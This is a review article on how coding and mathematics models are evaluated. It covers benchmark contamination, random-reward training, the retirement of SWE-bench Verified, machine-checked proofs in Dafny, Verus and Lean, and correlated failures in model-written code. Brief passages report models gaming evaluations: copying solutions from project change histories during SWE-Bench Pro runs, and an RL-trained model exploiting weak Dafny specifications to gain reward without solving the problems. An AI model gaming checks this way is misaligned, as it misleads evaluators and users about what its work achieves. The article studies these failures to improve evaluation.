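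These gains make it hard to separate memory from learning, because a model that improves on unseen problems isn't just recalling their answers. But on MuSR the improvement didn't extend to the related benchmark of detective puzzles. Spiesberger and colleagues call this pattern shallow generalization. The evidence for this limit is weak, since Olmo 3 scored 28% on the detective puzzles and guessing would give about 24%. A model that scores this close to chance might not show an improvement in reasoning even if it had one.

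On MBPP, the semantic duplicates seem to have taught the model some Python that was useful elsewhere. The presence of duplicates for every MBPP problem is also less concerning because the problems are elementary exercises. Any large collection of Python code will contain functions that flatten lists, and a model trained without such code would program poorly. For problems this simple, soft contamination is hard to distinguish from ordinary training on basic code.

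Holding back some of a benchmark's problems doesn't ensure that a model's score is unaffected by problems it saw in training. This exposure can help explain a gap between two models only if one had more of it or benefited more from it. Most developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders usually can't count the copies of test problems in it.

### Completing a problem from its opening words

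Researchers can still look for signs of memory in a model's answers. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models only the beginning of a mathematics problem and let them continue. One problem in MATH500 asks how many integers *n* greater than 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect *n*th power. Given the words up to "*n* > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the question exactly and gave the correct answer, 7. Llama-3.1-8B continued with a different question about divisors.

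Given the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, and Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8%. Qwen gave the correct answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. The comparison with Llama matters because some endings are easy to guess. Llama completed 17.8% of the problems when given 80% of the text.

Neither model completed any of the LiveMathBench problems released in May 2025 when given the first 60% of each question. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 6 of the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, but none of the 30 from 2025. Good general knowledge of how people write mathematics problems would not produce such a sharp drop.

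This completion test can show that a model has memorised problems, but a model that fails it may still have benefited from exposure. It may have learned from a problem without storing the wording, or it may have seen only semantic duplicates.

### Training with random rewards

This kind of memorization may explain a strange result from 2025. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning, rewarding its answers at random. Its score on MATH500 rose by 21.4 points, while the same training hardly helped Llama.

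It is surprising that training with random rewards has any effect. In the usual method, the model writes several answers to each question, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. When the rewards are random, these changes should cancel out over many questions.

Shao and colleagues suggested that the effects of random rewards don't cancel out because the training method limits how much a token's probability can rise, relative to its current value. With a limit of 20%, a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6, but a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Training with random rewards might therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. For Qwen2.5-Math, they pointed to its habit of writing Python code as part of its reasoning, even though it couldn't run the code.

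Wu, Zhang and colleagues think the training strengthens the model's memory of the test. To check, they generated new arithmetic problems with random numbers and operations, which Qwen could not have seen. Training with correct rewards steadily improved its accuracy on these problems, but random rewards gave no reliable improvement. They also found that the untrained model scored worse on MATH500 with a chat template than without one, and that much of the apparent gain from training came from making up that difference.

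Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, found that during training with incorrect rewards, Qwen2.5-Math assigned higher probability to the correct MATH500 answers but lower probability to the text as a whole, including the questions. In Llama, both probabilities fell. They also copied the activity of single layers from the trained model into the original one and measured how much of the accuracy gain carried over. This led them to layers 18 to 20, where scaling the output of particular neurons strengthened or weakened the recall of answers. On LiveMathBench, accuracy rose slightly, but it rose on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. Yan and colleagues attribute this to format rather than memory.

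The results on Minerva Math fit the contamination account less well. Apart from MATH500, it showed the largest gains, yet when the completion test gave Qwen2.5-Math the first 60% of each problem, the model reproduced the rest for only 1 of 272. Either the model learned these problems without memorizing their wording, or something else raised its score.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) propose in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that training with random rewards does less damage to stronger models, because a model that already answers most questions correctly produces few wrong answers for the rewards to reinforce. They report gains for stronger Llama and QwQ models as well. Contamination of Qwen can't explain the gains for Llama, but QwQ may be contaminated too, since it comes from the same developer. The researchers also calculate that the limit on probability changes is too weak to teach the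 model anything by itself, though it makes the model's answers less varied.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with two versions of OLMo-2, an older open model. One came from the end of pretraining and the other from just after the start of the next phase, which used more task-focused data. In each test, both versions trained on the same answers with the same random rewards. When the later version had written the answers, it gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier version gained 2.9. When the earlier version had written them, the later version gained 4.5 and the earlier version 0.6. The share of wrong answers was the same for both versions, so it can't account for the difference between them.

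The test problems in this study were newly generated, so leaked answers can't explain the gains either. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem step by step. The best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, measured accuracy never exceeded 23%. Training seems to have strengthened a way of answering that the model had already learned. This fits a broader version of Shao and colleagues' idea, but it doesn't show that reasoning in code specifically was strengthened.

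The best run overstates how much random rewards help. In the experiment with shared answers, one run of the later model rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, but the average gain in that group was 4.5 points. Training with random rewards occasionally improves a model but often does little.

Qwen2.5-Math had clearly memorised much of MATH500, and that probably contributed to its gains there. Memorised answers may also explain part of Wang and Heckel's result, in which the base version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B caught up with its tuned versions after equal preparation. But the 2026 results show that contamination isn't necessary for a gain, since practice with a kind of task can prepare a model to improve in the same way.

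These experiments all concern mathematics, where the answer is usually a single number. A program is much longer, and a model can't pass tests by recalling one token. The evidence that models remember solutions to programming tasks comes from other sources.

### Why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 reported bugs from 12 public Python projects. A model gets the bug report and the code from before the fix, and its change must pass tests that the model can't see. OpenAI published this selection in August 2024, after software engineers reviewed the tasks, and it became a standard measure of coding ability. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and asked other developers to do the same.

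OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. One is that many tests reject correct solutions. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of one particular solution, and in 18.8% they checked for functions that the description didn't mention.

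The 59.4% applies only to these difficult tasks. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark, and OpenAI did not audit the other 362. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark independently, labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page but cites its own earlier estimate that only 5% to 10% of tasks contain errors. The tests can also be too lenient. In an experiment described in *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), an automated attacker found, for 28.5% of the sampled tasks, a change that was known to be wrong but still passed the tests.

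OpenAI's other reason is that models had been trained on some of the tasks. To see what three models could reproduce, it had GPT-5 prompt them for up to 15 turns on every task. GPT-5 had the official solution, so another model checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5's prompts hadn't revealed it. GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact fix for one task from a fragment of the description. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a passage of code changed by a fix, along with the programmer's comment above it. Gemini 3 Flash produced details of a task's description and fix from the task's ID number alone.

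A model that has memorized the original repair can pass tests that require details missing from the task description. One task is to make a program display type information, and its tests require a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions. A model that solves the problem but gives the function another name fails. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning for one of them, it mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the task did not clearly ask for, and it correctly recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced the parameter.

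When tests are faulty, a model with more exposure to the problems in training can therefore score higher than another model that fixes the bug equally well. How often this happened is unknown, because OpenAI published examples but no count of remembered tasks for each model. Without those counts, readers can't correct the scores or tell which model gained the most.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. The same questioning had found fewer signs that models had memorized its tasks, and no model had reproduced a complete repair. But OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. An automated review with human supervision had identified 200 broken tasks, and a separate group of engineers had identified 249. A later version by Dan and colleagues repairs or removes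 even more.

Models can also copy solutions during the test, which is a separate problem from having seen them in training. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories. Epoch AI deletes the later history and blocks network access in its runs, but neither measure affects what a model remembers from training. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) argues that every leaderboard should publish its audits and leakage checks, along with a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks.

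### New problems, variants and private tests

The simplest defence is to write new problems after the models' training has ended. The completion test suggests that this prevents exact duplicates. But a new contest problem often needs an old algorithm, so semantic duplicates may already be in the training data. Later models may also be trained on the new problems, so someone who compares a model from January with one from December needs problems written after December. These may be harder or easier than the old ones, which makes it difficult to compare the new scores with earlier results.

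Another defence is to test related problems. For the list-flattening exercise, one variant might flatten only the first two levels, and another might keep any inner list that contains text. If a model solves the published problem 95% of the time and its variants 60% of the time, memorisation is a likely explanation, provided that the variants are no harder. To help check their difficulty, an evaluator can test a model trained before the original problem was published. A generator like the one for random arithmetic can produce new variants for every test.

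A model tested on variants may still have trained on problems of the same kind. The semantic duplicates of MuSR problems were variants, and training on them raised accuracy by about 20 points on problems from the same benchmark that the model hadn't seen. Training on thousands of problems from a public generator could give the same benefit without the model memorizing any test answers. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend also testing each model on a related benchmark on which it scores well above chance. If only the score on the target benchmark rises, the gain is probably limited to that kind of problem.

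Writing private tests is the best way to keep the test problems themselves out of the training data, and OpenAI now favours tasks that experts write in private. But public code can still contain semantic duplicates of a private task. Using a rare programming language reduces that risk but doesn't remove it, because a model may have learned the algorithm from Python code. If a model runs only on its provider's servers, evaluators also have to send the provider the problems, so the test stays private only if the provider doesn't keep them for training.

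Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. OpenAI could audit both SWE-bench benchmarks because it had access to the task descriptions, tests and reference solutions. If 30% of the tasks in a private benchmark were broken, a buyer who saw only the scores couldn't tell.

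## Code with machine-checked proofs in Dafny, Verus and Lean

Even a test suite without errors covers only the inputs it contains. Formal verification replaces the tests with a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification for every permitted input. The specification must be written in formal logic, and a proof checker accepts the program only if the proof is complete. Language models can write both the program and the proof, but how many tasks they complete depends on the model, the verification language and the number of attempts.

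### A proof for a short program

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in proof checker. Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *AxDafny*, illustrate it with a method that adds the whole numbers from 0 to *n*. The similar method below adds the first *n* odd numbers, which always gives *n*² (for example, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9):

```dafny
method SumOdd(n: int) returns (total: int)
  requires n >= 0
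  ensures total == n * n
{
  var k := 0;
  total := 0;
  while k < n
    invariant 0 <= k <= n
    invariant total == k * k
  {
    total := total + 2 * k + 1;
    k := k + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is the precondition, which limits the inputs. The `ensures` line is the postcondition, which specifies what must be true of the result. The two `invariant` lines are loop invariants, which must be true before the loop starts and after every pass. The remaining lines are ordinary code.

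The checker can't run the loop for every possible *n*, so it proves three facts about the invariants:

- They are true at the start, when *k* and *total* are both 0.
- Each pass keeps them true. If *total* is *k*², adding 2*k* + 1 gives (*k* + 1)², which is the same formula for the next value of *k*.
- They imply the postcondition when the loop ends. The loop ends only when *k* is at least *n*, and the first invariant says *k* is at most *n*, so *k* equals *n*.

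The checker also has to prove that the loop ends, which it does because *n* − *k* shrinks with every pass.

Swapping the two lines inside the loop would make the sum too large, and the second proof would fail. A proof can also fail when the program is correct. Deleting the first invariant wouldn't change what the program does, but the checker would reject it because it could no longer rule out that *k* is greater than *n* at the end.

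### How much of the proof the model writes

Nobody had to write out the algebra for this method because Dafny turns the program and its annotations into logical formulas and passes them to an SMT solver, a program that searches for proofs automatically. Verus does the same for Rust, a language for fast, low-level software. Rust's integers have a fixed size, so a Verus proof must also show that no calculation goes outside their range.

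Lean is a language for both programs and mathematical proofs. The model writes more of the proof than it does in Dafny or Verus, mostly as commands called tactics, and can cite theorems from a large library called mathlib. A small program called the kernel then checks every step.

*AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the same function in all three languages. The function searches a sorted list for the first element that is not smaller than a target, and the proof must show that no later element is smaller than the target either. The Dafny version only asserts this, and the solver proves it. The Verus version converts positions in the list to mathematical integers, then specifies which elements to compare. The Lean version treats the found element and the later ones as separate cases, and names the theorem that combines two inequalities.

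Lean takes more work than Dafny or Verus, but it leaves less code to trust because its kernel is much smaller than an SMT solver. Zhao and colleagues note that SMT solvers are very large programs with a history of bugs, and a bug could make Dafny or Verus accept a false proof.

### The 2025 vericoding benchmark

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues published 12,504 formal specifications in *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (September 2025). Vericoding is their term for writing a program and its proof from a formal specification. The tasks came from programming exercises, documentation for mathematical software and earlier verification benchmarks. Language models translated many of them between the three languages. The main comparison used about 2,300 tasks in Dafny, 2,200 in Verus and 2,400 in Lean. It left out 4,006 other Lean tasks because their specifications were weaker.

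All nine models got the same prompt template for a given language and a specification with blanks for the code and proof. A script rejected known ways of bypassing the checker, such as `sorry`, which marks an unfinished proof in Lean. If the proof failed, the model received the error messages and tried again, up to five attempts in total, or ten for the BigNum tasks, which involve arithmetic on very large numbers. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved within these limits, so the results are not pass@1.

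| Model | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.5 | 24.6 | 10.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 66.9 | 16.5 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5 | 66.1 | 30.9 | 17.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.6 | 19.9 | 11.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.0 | 24.1 | 10.9 |
| Grok Code | 53.0 | 15.5 | 4.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | 42.0 | 16.6 | 1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.2 | 9.8 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 36.2 | 6.1 | 0.0 |
| Model union | 82.2 | 44.2 | 26.8 |

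Claude Opus 4.1 led in Dafny, and GPT-5 led in Verus and Lean. Opus's 1.4-point lead over GPT-5 in Dafny is about one standard error, so it could easily be chance. But GPT-5's leads over Opus of 6.3 points in Verus and 7.2 in Lean are too large to be easily explained by chance, so how the two models compare depends on the language. The effect of language is even clearer for GPT-5-mini, which nearly matched the best model in Dafny but solved only about half as many Verus tasks as GPT-5.

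Which model did better also varied between sets of tasks in the same language. On 172 Verus tasks from the VerifiedCogen collection, Opus solved 63.4% and GPT-5 solved 49.4%. On 581 Verus tasks based on the documentation of NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, Opus solved 29.7% and GPT-5 solved 47.5%.

### What the model union adds

The model union is the share of tasks solved by at least one model. In Verus, it was 13.3 points higher than GPT-5's score, so the other eight models together solved about a fifth of the tasks that GPT-5 failed. In Dafny, the other models together solved 45% of the tasks that Opus failed. In Lean, they solved only 11% of the tasks that GPT-5 failed.

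A proof checker can identify the answer that meets the specification, so a user can try one model after another and solve every problem that at least one of them solves. This isn't possible for ordinary code without good tests.

The benefit would have been much larger if the models had failed on unrelated tasks, with a union of about 84% in Verus. When one model failed a task, many others usually failed it too, probably because some tasks were too hard for all of them.

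Part of the benefit may also come from more attempts. Nine models with five attempts each make 45 attempts at a task, and a single model would probably solve more tasks too if it had that many. Bursuc and colleagues didn't test this, so it's unclear how much of the 13.3 points comes from using different models.

### Why the scores differed between languages

Much of the gap between Lean's union score and the higher Verus score comes from one group of tasks. In the Lean version of 603 NumPy tasks, the specifications used a feature that was new at the time, and the union was only 7.6%. Without these tasks and their counterparts, the union would have been about 84% in Dafny, 40% in Verus and 33% in Lean, narrowing the gap between Verus and Lean from 17 points to 7. On the 62 BigNum tasks, the models together solved more in Lean (8) than in Verus (3). Translation may have affected this result,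 because some of the Verus specifications differed from the Dafny originals.

AlgoVeri avoids this problem because experts wrote matching specifications in all three languages for 77 textbook algorithms. Gemini 3 Flash, with 15 rounds of repair, solved 31 of them in Dafny, 19 in Verus and 6 in Lean. GPT-5.3 Codex, with 8 rounds, solved 33 in Dafny and 9 each in Verus and Lean. These counts include only programs that passed the proof checker and that an LLM reviewer judged to use the requested algorithm. With a single series of repair rounds, six of the seven models did best in Dafny. Five of the seven did better in Verus than in Lean, and the other two did equally well in both.

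Dafny's automatic solver can help explain why Dafny was easier than Lean, but Verus also uses a solver and was harder than Dafny. Gemini's errors suggest another reason. Gemini fixed most of its syntax and type errors in Dafny within a few rounds and could then work on the proof, but in Verus such errors continued through all 15 rounds. Verus code has to follow both Rust's strict rules and Verus's own, and there is little of it for a model to learn from.

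Dafny code is scarce too. Breen and colleagues found about 120,000 Dafny files on GitHub, compared with 400 million Python files. Scarce training data also lowers accuracy in ordinary languages, but the Dafny results show that good automation can partly make up for it.

Bursuc and colleagues suspect that Lean's low scores had a different cause, mainly training data that contained many mathematical proofs but few proofs about programs. This is plausible, but they didn't vary the training data to test it. In AlgoVeri, Gemini often cited Lean theorems that don't exist. More training might fix that, but so might a tool for searching the library.

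### Results in 2026

In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) gave newer models 423 of the benchmark's Lean tasks. The first test used nearly the original procedure, with five attempts and the models' reasoning turned off. In the second, the models could reason, search Lean's library and build on their earlier attempts in one conversation. Each search or submission used one of their ten calls per task. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved, for five of the models.

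| Model | Original procedure | With reasoning and search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 24.6 | 60.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14.7 | 29.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10.2 | 22.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.9 | 19.4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.0 | 36.6 |

Under the original procedure, GPT-5.4 did only slightly better than GPT-5, which had solved 22.5% of the same tasks in 2025. The second test changed the ranking as well as the scores. GPT-5.4 mini, which had solved no tasks in the first test, came second.

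The original harness also put some models at a disadvantage because it graded only the first block of code in each response. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote more than one block in 54% of its responses, and the harness ignored any corrections in the later blocks.

The second test also shows that the union can add little when one model is much stronger than the rest. Six models together solved 263 tasks, only eight more than GPT-5.4 alone. When Yao allowed GPT-5.4 up to 50 calls per task, it solved 95.0% by itself, a much larger gain than the five weaker models provided.

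*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,006 programming-contest problems in Rust, with specifications and proofs in Verus. GPT-5.5, the best of ten models in May 2026, wrote correct code for 97.5% of the problems. But when it was given the code and specification and had one attempt at the proof, it succeeded on only 13.8%.

By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had proved the programs correct for every problem in a slightly earlier version of the benchmark. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) translated that version's 1,007 programs and their specifications into Lean, which gave 1,325 theorems to prove. Opus could run Lean without limit and submit each proof up to 40 times, and 71% of the proofs passed on the first submission. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20.

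These conditions were much easier than allowing a single attempt, so Serbanuta and colleagues also ran Opus on the original Verus task. They chose the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs and allowed up to ten attempts at each. Opus proved 49, including 18 on the first attempt. Its training data may have included some of the answers, because the Verus proofs had been public since May. Nobody had published Lean proofs of these theorems, so Opus can't have memorised them, though it may have learned useful invariants from the Verus versions.

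The same researchers compared nine models on ten of the Lean theorems, with up to ten submissions each. The table shows how many theorems the models proved at three of the five reasoning settings, and the cost per proof at the middle one of those three.

| Model | Low | High | Max | Cost per proof (high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | $5.41 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 10 | 10 | $2.28 |
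| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10 | 10 | 10 | $1.56 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10 | 10 | 10 | $0.39 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 9 | 10 | 10 | $1.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 9 | 10 | 10 | $0.97 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 8 | 10 | 10 | $0.62 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0 | 3 | 8 | $0.19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |

Ten theorems are too few to rank the strongest models, and the GPT and Claude models ran in different harnesses. Seven of the nine models proved all ten at high effort, but their costs differed by a factor of 14, so price may matter more than accuracy when choosing between them for work of this difficulty.

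Feedback from the proof checker can also narrow the gap between models. Breen and colleagues tested two models on DafnyBench, a set of 782 programs missing their invariants and other proof annotations. With one attempt, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 68.5% and GPT-5.5 completed 54.6%. With up to 20 attempts and feedback after each, they reached 92.7% and 88.9%, so the gap fell from 13.9 points to 3.8.

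The prompt also affects accuracy when it doesn't specify the program's form. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (Erfan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models on writing Dafny programs and specifications from descriptions in ordinary language. With the description alone, nearly every attempt failed. GPT-OSS 120B solved none of the 11 problems this way, but solved 9 when it also received the method's signature (its name, inputs and outputs) and the checker's error messages. With only 11 problems, the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

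### What a weaker model costs

Serbanuta and colleagues also had GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest model they tested, try all 1,325 theorems first. It proved 1,146, and Claude Opus 5.5 proved the other 179. The recorded cost was $643, compared with $1,792 for Opus alone, but the $643 omits some Luna sessions whose cost wasn't recorded. Luna's proofs are as trustworthy as those from Opus because Lean checked them all in the same way.

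When a weak model writes ordinary code, its mistakes may reach the user if the tests miss them. With a sound proof checker, most mistakes cause the proof to fail instead. Relying on one weak model therefore mainly means that more tasks go unsolved, since the checker still rejects wrong proofs. A second model can increase the number of solved tasks, but it isn't needed to check the proofs of accepted programs.

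This protection works only if the model can't weaken the specification or bypass the checker. Serbanuta and colleagues required every theorem statement to stay unchanged and allowed only Lean's three standard axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Their results also depend on a faithful translation from Rust to Lean. They ran the translated programs for 105 of the problems on 19,555 test cases and found no differences, but they didn't run the others.

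A proof also guarantees only the properties written in the specification. Breen and colleagues tested 127 programs that Dafny had accepted for easy and medium contest problems. Only 38 passed the contests' tests. Another 83 were too slow and 6 used too much memory, but none gave a wrong answer. The specifications didn't limit time or memory, and Dafny's conversion of the programs to Python slowed some of them.

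### Weak and vacuous specifications

A more serious danger is a specification that allows wrong answers. It is vacuous if it places no real requirement on the result. This Dafny program is supposed to return the largest number in a list, and the checker accepts it:

```dafny
predicate MaxCorrect(nums: seq<int>, result: int) {
  result >= 0
}

method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (result: int)
  ensures MaxCorrect(nums, result)
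{
  result := 0;
}
```

For the list 5, 3, 7, the program returns 0. The proof is valid because the specification, despite its name, only requires that the result isn't negative. Requiring the result to be at least as large as every element would still be too weak, since a program could return 1,000 for this list. The specification must also require that the result is in the list.

*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.7 wrote Dafny programs for the HumanEval problems, using a method and prompt from earlier research. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the 1,640 programs. However, 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, so Dafny had proved little more than that they would finish without crashing. Only 77.4% of the programs passed a stricter version of HumanEval's tests.

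The model may have been following the example in the prompt rather than trying to avoid a difficult proof. The example also had no postcondition, and it put the expected results in statements that Dafny checks only when the program runs.

Vempaty and colleagues also report that only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a postcondition that referred to a separately defined part of the specification, as `MaxCorrect` does. This figure is less informative because it would include the useless `MaxCorrect` but exclude a postcondition written directly into the method, like the one in `SumOdd`, even if it is good.

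The researchers then tested their own system, which requires such a reference in every part of a program. Among programs that passed all its checks, 11.48% failed hidden tests on one set of Rust problems and 14.82% failed on problems from VeriContest. Weak specifications are a likely cause, but the totals may also include failures caused by errors in the translation to Rust or in the tests.

A program can also be correct while its specification is poor. Of 1,316 VeriContest programs that had a valid proof and passed the hidden tests, only 535 also had specifications that passed the benchmark's checks. Those checks compare the preconditions with the intended ones and test whether the postcondition accepts correct results and rejects wrong ones. A weak specification does no harm while the program is correct, but it can let an error through if someone changes the program later.

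Weak specifications also occur in benchmarks that researchers have reviewed. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful vericoding answers by hand and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations. The vericoding scores therefore include some proofs of statements that were easier than intended.

Training can teach a model to exploit such weaknesses. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) rewarded a model whenever Dafny accepted its program. The success rate rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but Tan found that the model was often exploiting gaps in the specifications instead of solving the problems. After Tan removed the tasks with weak specifications and let the model revise its answers, training raised the success rate from 9.7% to 31.1%.

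A second model or a person may therefore be more useful for checking the specification than for checking the proof. If one model misreads a request and writes both the specification and the program, both can contain the same mistake, and the proof will still succeed.

Testing specifications on answers known to be wrong can reveal weak ones. Xie and colleagues did this for VeriContest and found 60 incomplete postconditions that earlier reviews had missed. One problem asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 for both if the number is absent. The original specification also accepted −9 and −8. Testing whether the faulty `MaxCorrect` accepts 0 as the maximum of 5, 3 and 7 would be enough to expose it.

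## Whether twelve models fail on the same tests

Ordinary code has no proof checker, but comparing the outputs of several programs for the same task can reveal wrong answers if the programs fail on different inputs. N-version programming runs separately written programs on the same input and takes the majority answer. Language models make the extra programs easy to produce, so the benefit depends mainly on how often the programs fail together. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens with twelve models and 224 programming-contest problems.

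Every model wrote programs in Python, Java, C++, C and Rust. One prompt only asked for a solution, another asked the model to reason step by step, and a third asked for an unconventional solution. Each model gave five answers for each combination of language and prompt, which made 900 programs per problem and 201,600 in total. Because every model answered every problem in every language and with every prompt, the researchers could separate the effects of model, language and prompt.

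### Choosing problems and filtering answers

The problems come from *PROBE* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026), a benchmark of 1,651 contest problems, each of which already had 150 model-written programs. To select problems of medium difficulty, Nogueira and colleagues dropped 824 as too hard, because fewer than half of the programs passed a third of the tests, and 342 as too easy, because more than half passed at least 95%. They also dropped 255 with short reference solutions and 6 that allowed several correct outputs.

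The six models that wrote PROBE's programs are all among the twelve, and four of those six are small open models, so "too hard" mostly means too hard for models with 7 to 16 billion parameters. Half of PROBE's problems are missing because they were too hard, and stronger models would probably make partial mistakes on many of them. The selection may also make failures overlap more. If most programs pass some of a problem's tests but few pass nearly all of them, the problem probably has a mixture of easy and hard tests.

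For the 224 remaining problems, the researchers built new test suites, each with ten ordinary tests and an average of 20.6 edge cases, such as the largest input the problem allows. They discarded every program that failed any of three basic tests, which removed 40.8% of the programs. Another 40.2% passed every test, and 19.0% passed the basic tests but failed at least one other.

The filter imitates N-version programming, where a program usually has to pass basic tests before its output counts in the vote. But the filter also limits the results on shared failures to about a third of the wrong programs. Many of the others probably didn't compile or crashed immediately. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026), an analysis of 86,726 programs with compilation or runtime errors, found that the types of error varied strongly between models and languages. The programs that passed the filter may therefore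 be more alike than the full set. However, a program that doesn't compile is easy to reject without a vote. Nogueira and colleagues' main conclusions stayed the same with looser and stricter filters.

### Correctness by model, language and prompt

The table shows the percentage of programs that passed every test.

| Factor | Fully correct programs (%) |
|---|---|
| Model | 80.0 (GPT-OSS), 78.9 (DeepSeek-V3.2), 71.2 (GPT-4.1-mini), 60.7 (Claude Haiku 4.5), 44.6 (Gemini 2.0 Flash), below 30 (the other seven) |
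| Language | 45.0 (Java), 42.6 (Python), 42.3 (C++), 36.2 (Rust), 34.8 (C) |
| Prompt | 42.8 (step by step), 40.0 (plain), 37.8 (unconventional) |

The paper describes all its metrics as calculated from the programs that passed the filter, but these percentages fit the full set of programs. Of all programs, 40.2% were fully correct, compared with 68% of those that passed the filter. Both the three prompt figures and the five language figures average 40.2%. The model figures can't be shares of the filtered programs either, because even if the filter had kept every program from the five named models, the overall average would be at most 56%, not 68%. If they are shares of all programs, the other seven models average 21%, which fits the description "below 30%".

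The model averages have a standard deviation of at least 24 points, compared with 4 for the languages and 2 for the prompts. As in the LeetCode experiment, the choice of model matters far more than the wording of the prompt. But the language matters more for some models than for others, which these averages can hide. Nogueira, Vieira and Campos found that the smaller open models did particularly badly in Rust.

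### A score for shared failures

Two poor programs will share some failures just because they fail often. To allow for this, Nogueira and colleagues compare the observed number of co-failures with an independence baseline. Suppose a problem has *T* tests, and programs *i* and *j* fail *F<sub>i</sub>* and *F<sub>j</sub>* of them. If the failures are unrelated, each test that *j* fails has a chance of *F<sub>i</sub>*/*T* of being one that *i* also fails. The expected number of co-failures is therefore

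$$E = \frac{F_iF_j}{T}$$

The actual number varies around this value by chance. If the same test could come up twice, the variance would be *F<sub>j</sub>* × (*F<sub>i</sub>*/*T*) × (1 − *F<sub>i</sub>*/*T*). Since a program can fail each test only once, the variance is smaller by a factor of (*T* − *F<sub>j</sub>*)/(*T* − 1). The score is the difference between the observed number *O* and the expected number, divided by the standard deviation:

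$$Z = \frac{O-E}{\sqrt{V}}, \qquad V = \frac{F_iF_j(T-F_i)(T-F_j)}{T^2(T-1)}$$

For example, if one program fails 6 of 30 tests and another fails 5, they would share one failure on average by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.83. If they share three, the score is (3 − 1)/0.83, or about 2.4. Unrelated programs would share three or more about 4% of the time. If they share none, the score is −1.2, so they fail together less often than expected.

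The score also depends on the number of tests, *T*, because it equals the correlation between the two programs' failures multiplied by √(*T* − 1). The correlation is 1 if the programs fail the same tests and 0 if their failures overlap only as much as expected by chance. In the example, it is 0.45. With ten tests, the highest possible score is 3. Two programs that each fail only one test reach this score if they fail the same one, which would happen by chance one time in ten. A high score for a single pair can therefore be weak evidence, and the average over many pairs is more informative.

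### Which programs fail together

The average score on the ordinary tests was 2.04. On the average problem, 65.9% of the pairs shared significantly more failures than expected. The table converts some of the scores to correlations, assuming the three basic tests are not among the ten ordinary ones.

| Programs compared | Average score | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 2.04 | 0.68 |
| Both in Python | 2.34 | 0.78 |
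| C and C++ | 2.09 | 0.70 |
| Python and Java | 1.88 | 0.63 |
| Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 2.40 | 0.80 |
| GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.80 | 0.27 |

The last two rows are the most and least correlated pairs of models. Weaker models tended to fail on the same tests as one another, while stronger models' failures overlapped less. The correlation between two programs was 0.36 higher on average when they came from the same model than when they came from different models. Using the same prompt made a difference of only 0.03, so the prompt for unconventional solutions, which slightly lowered correctness, did not make failures noticeably more independent.

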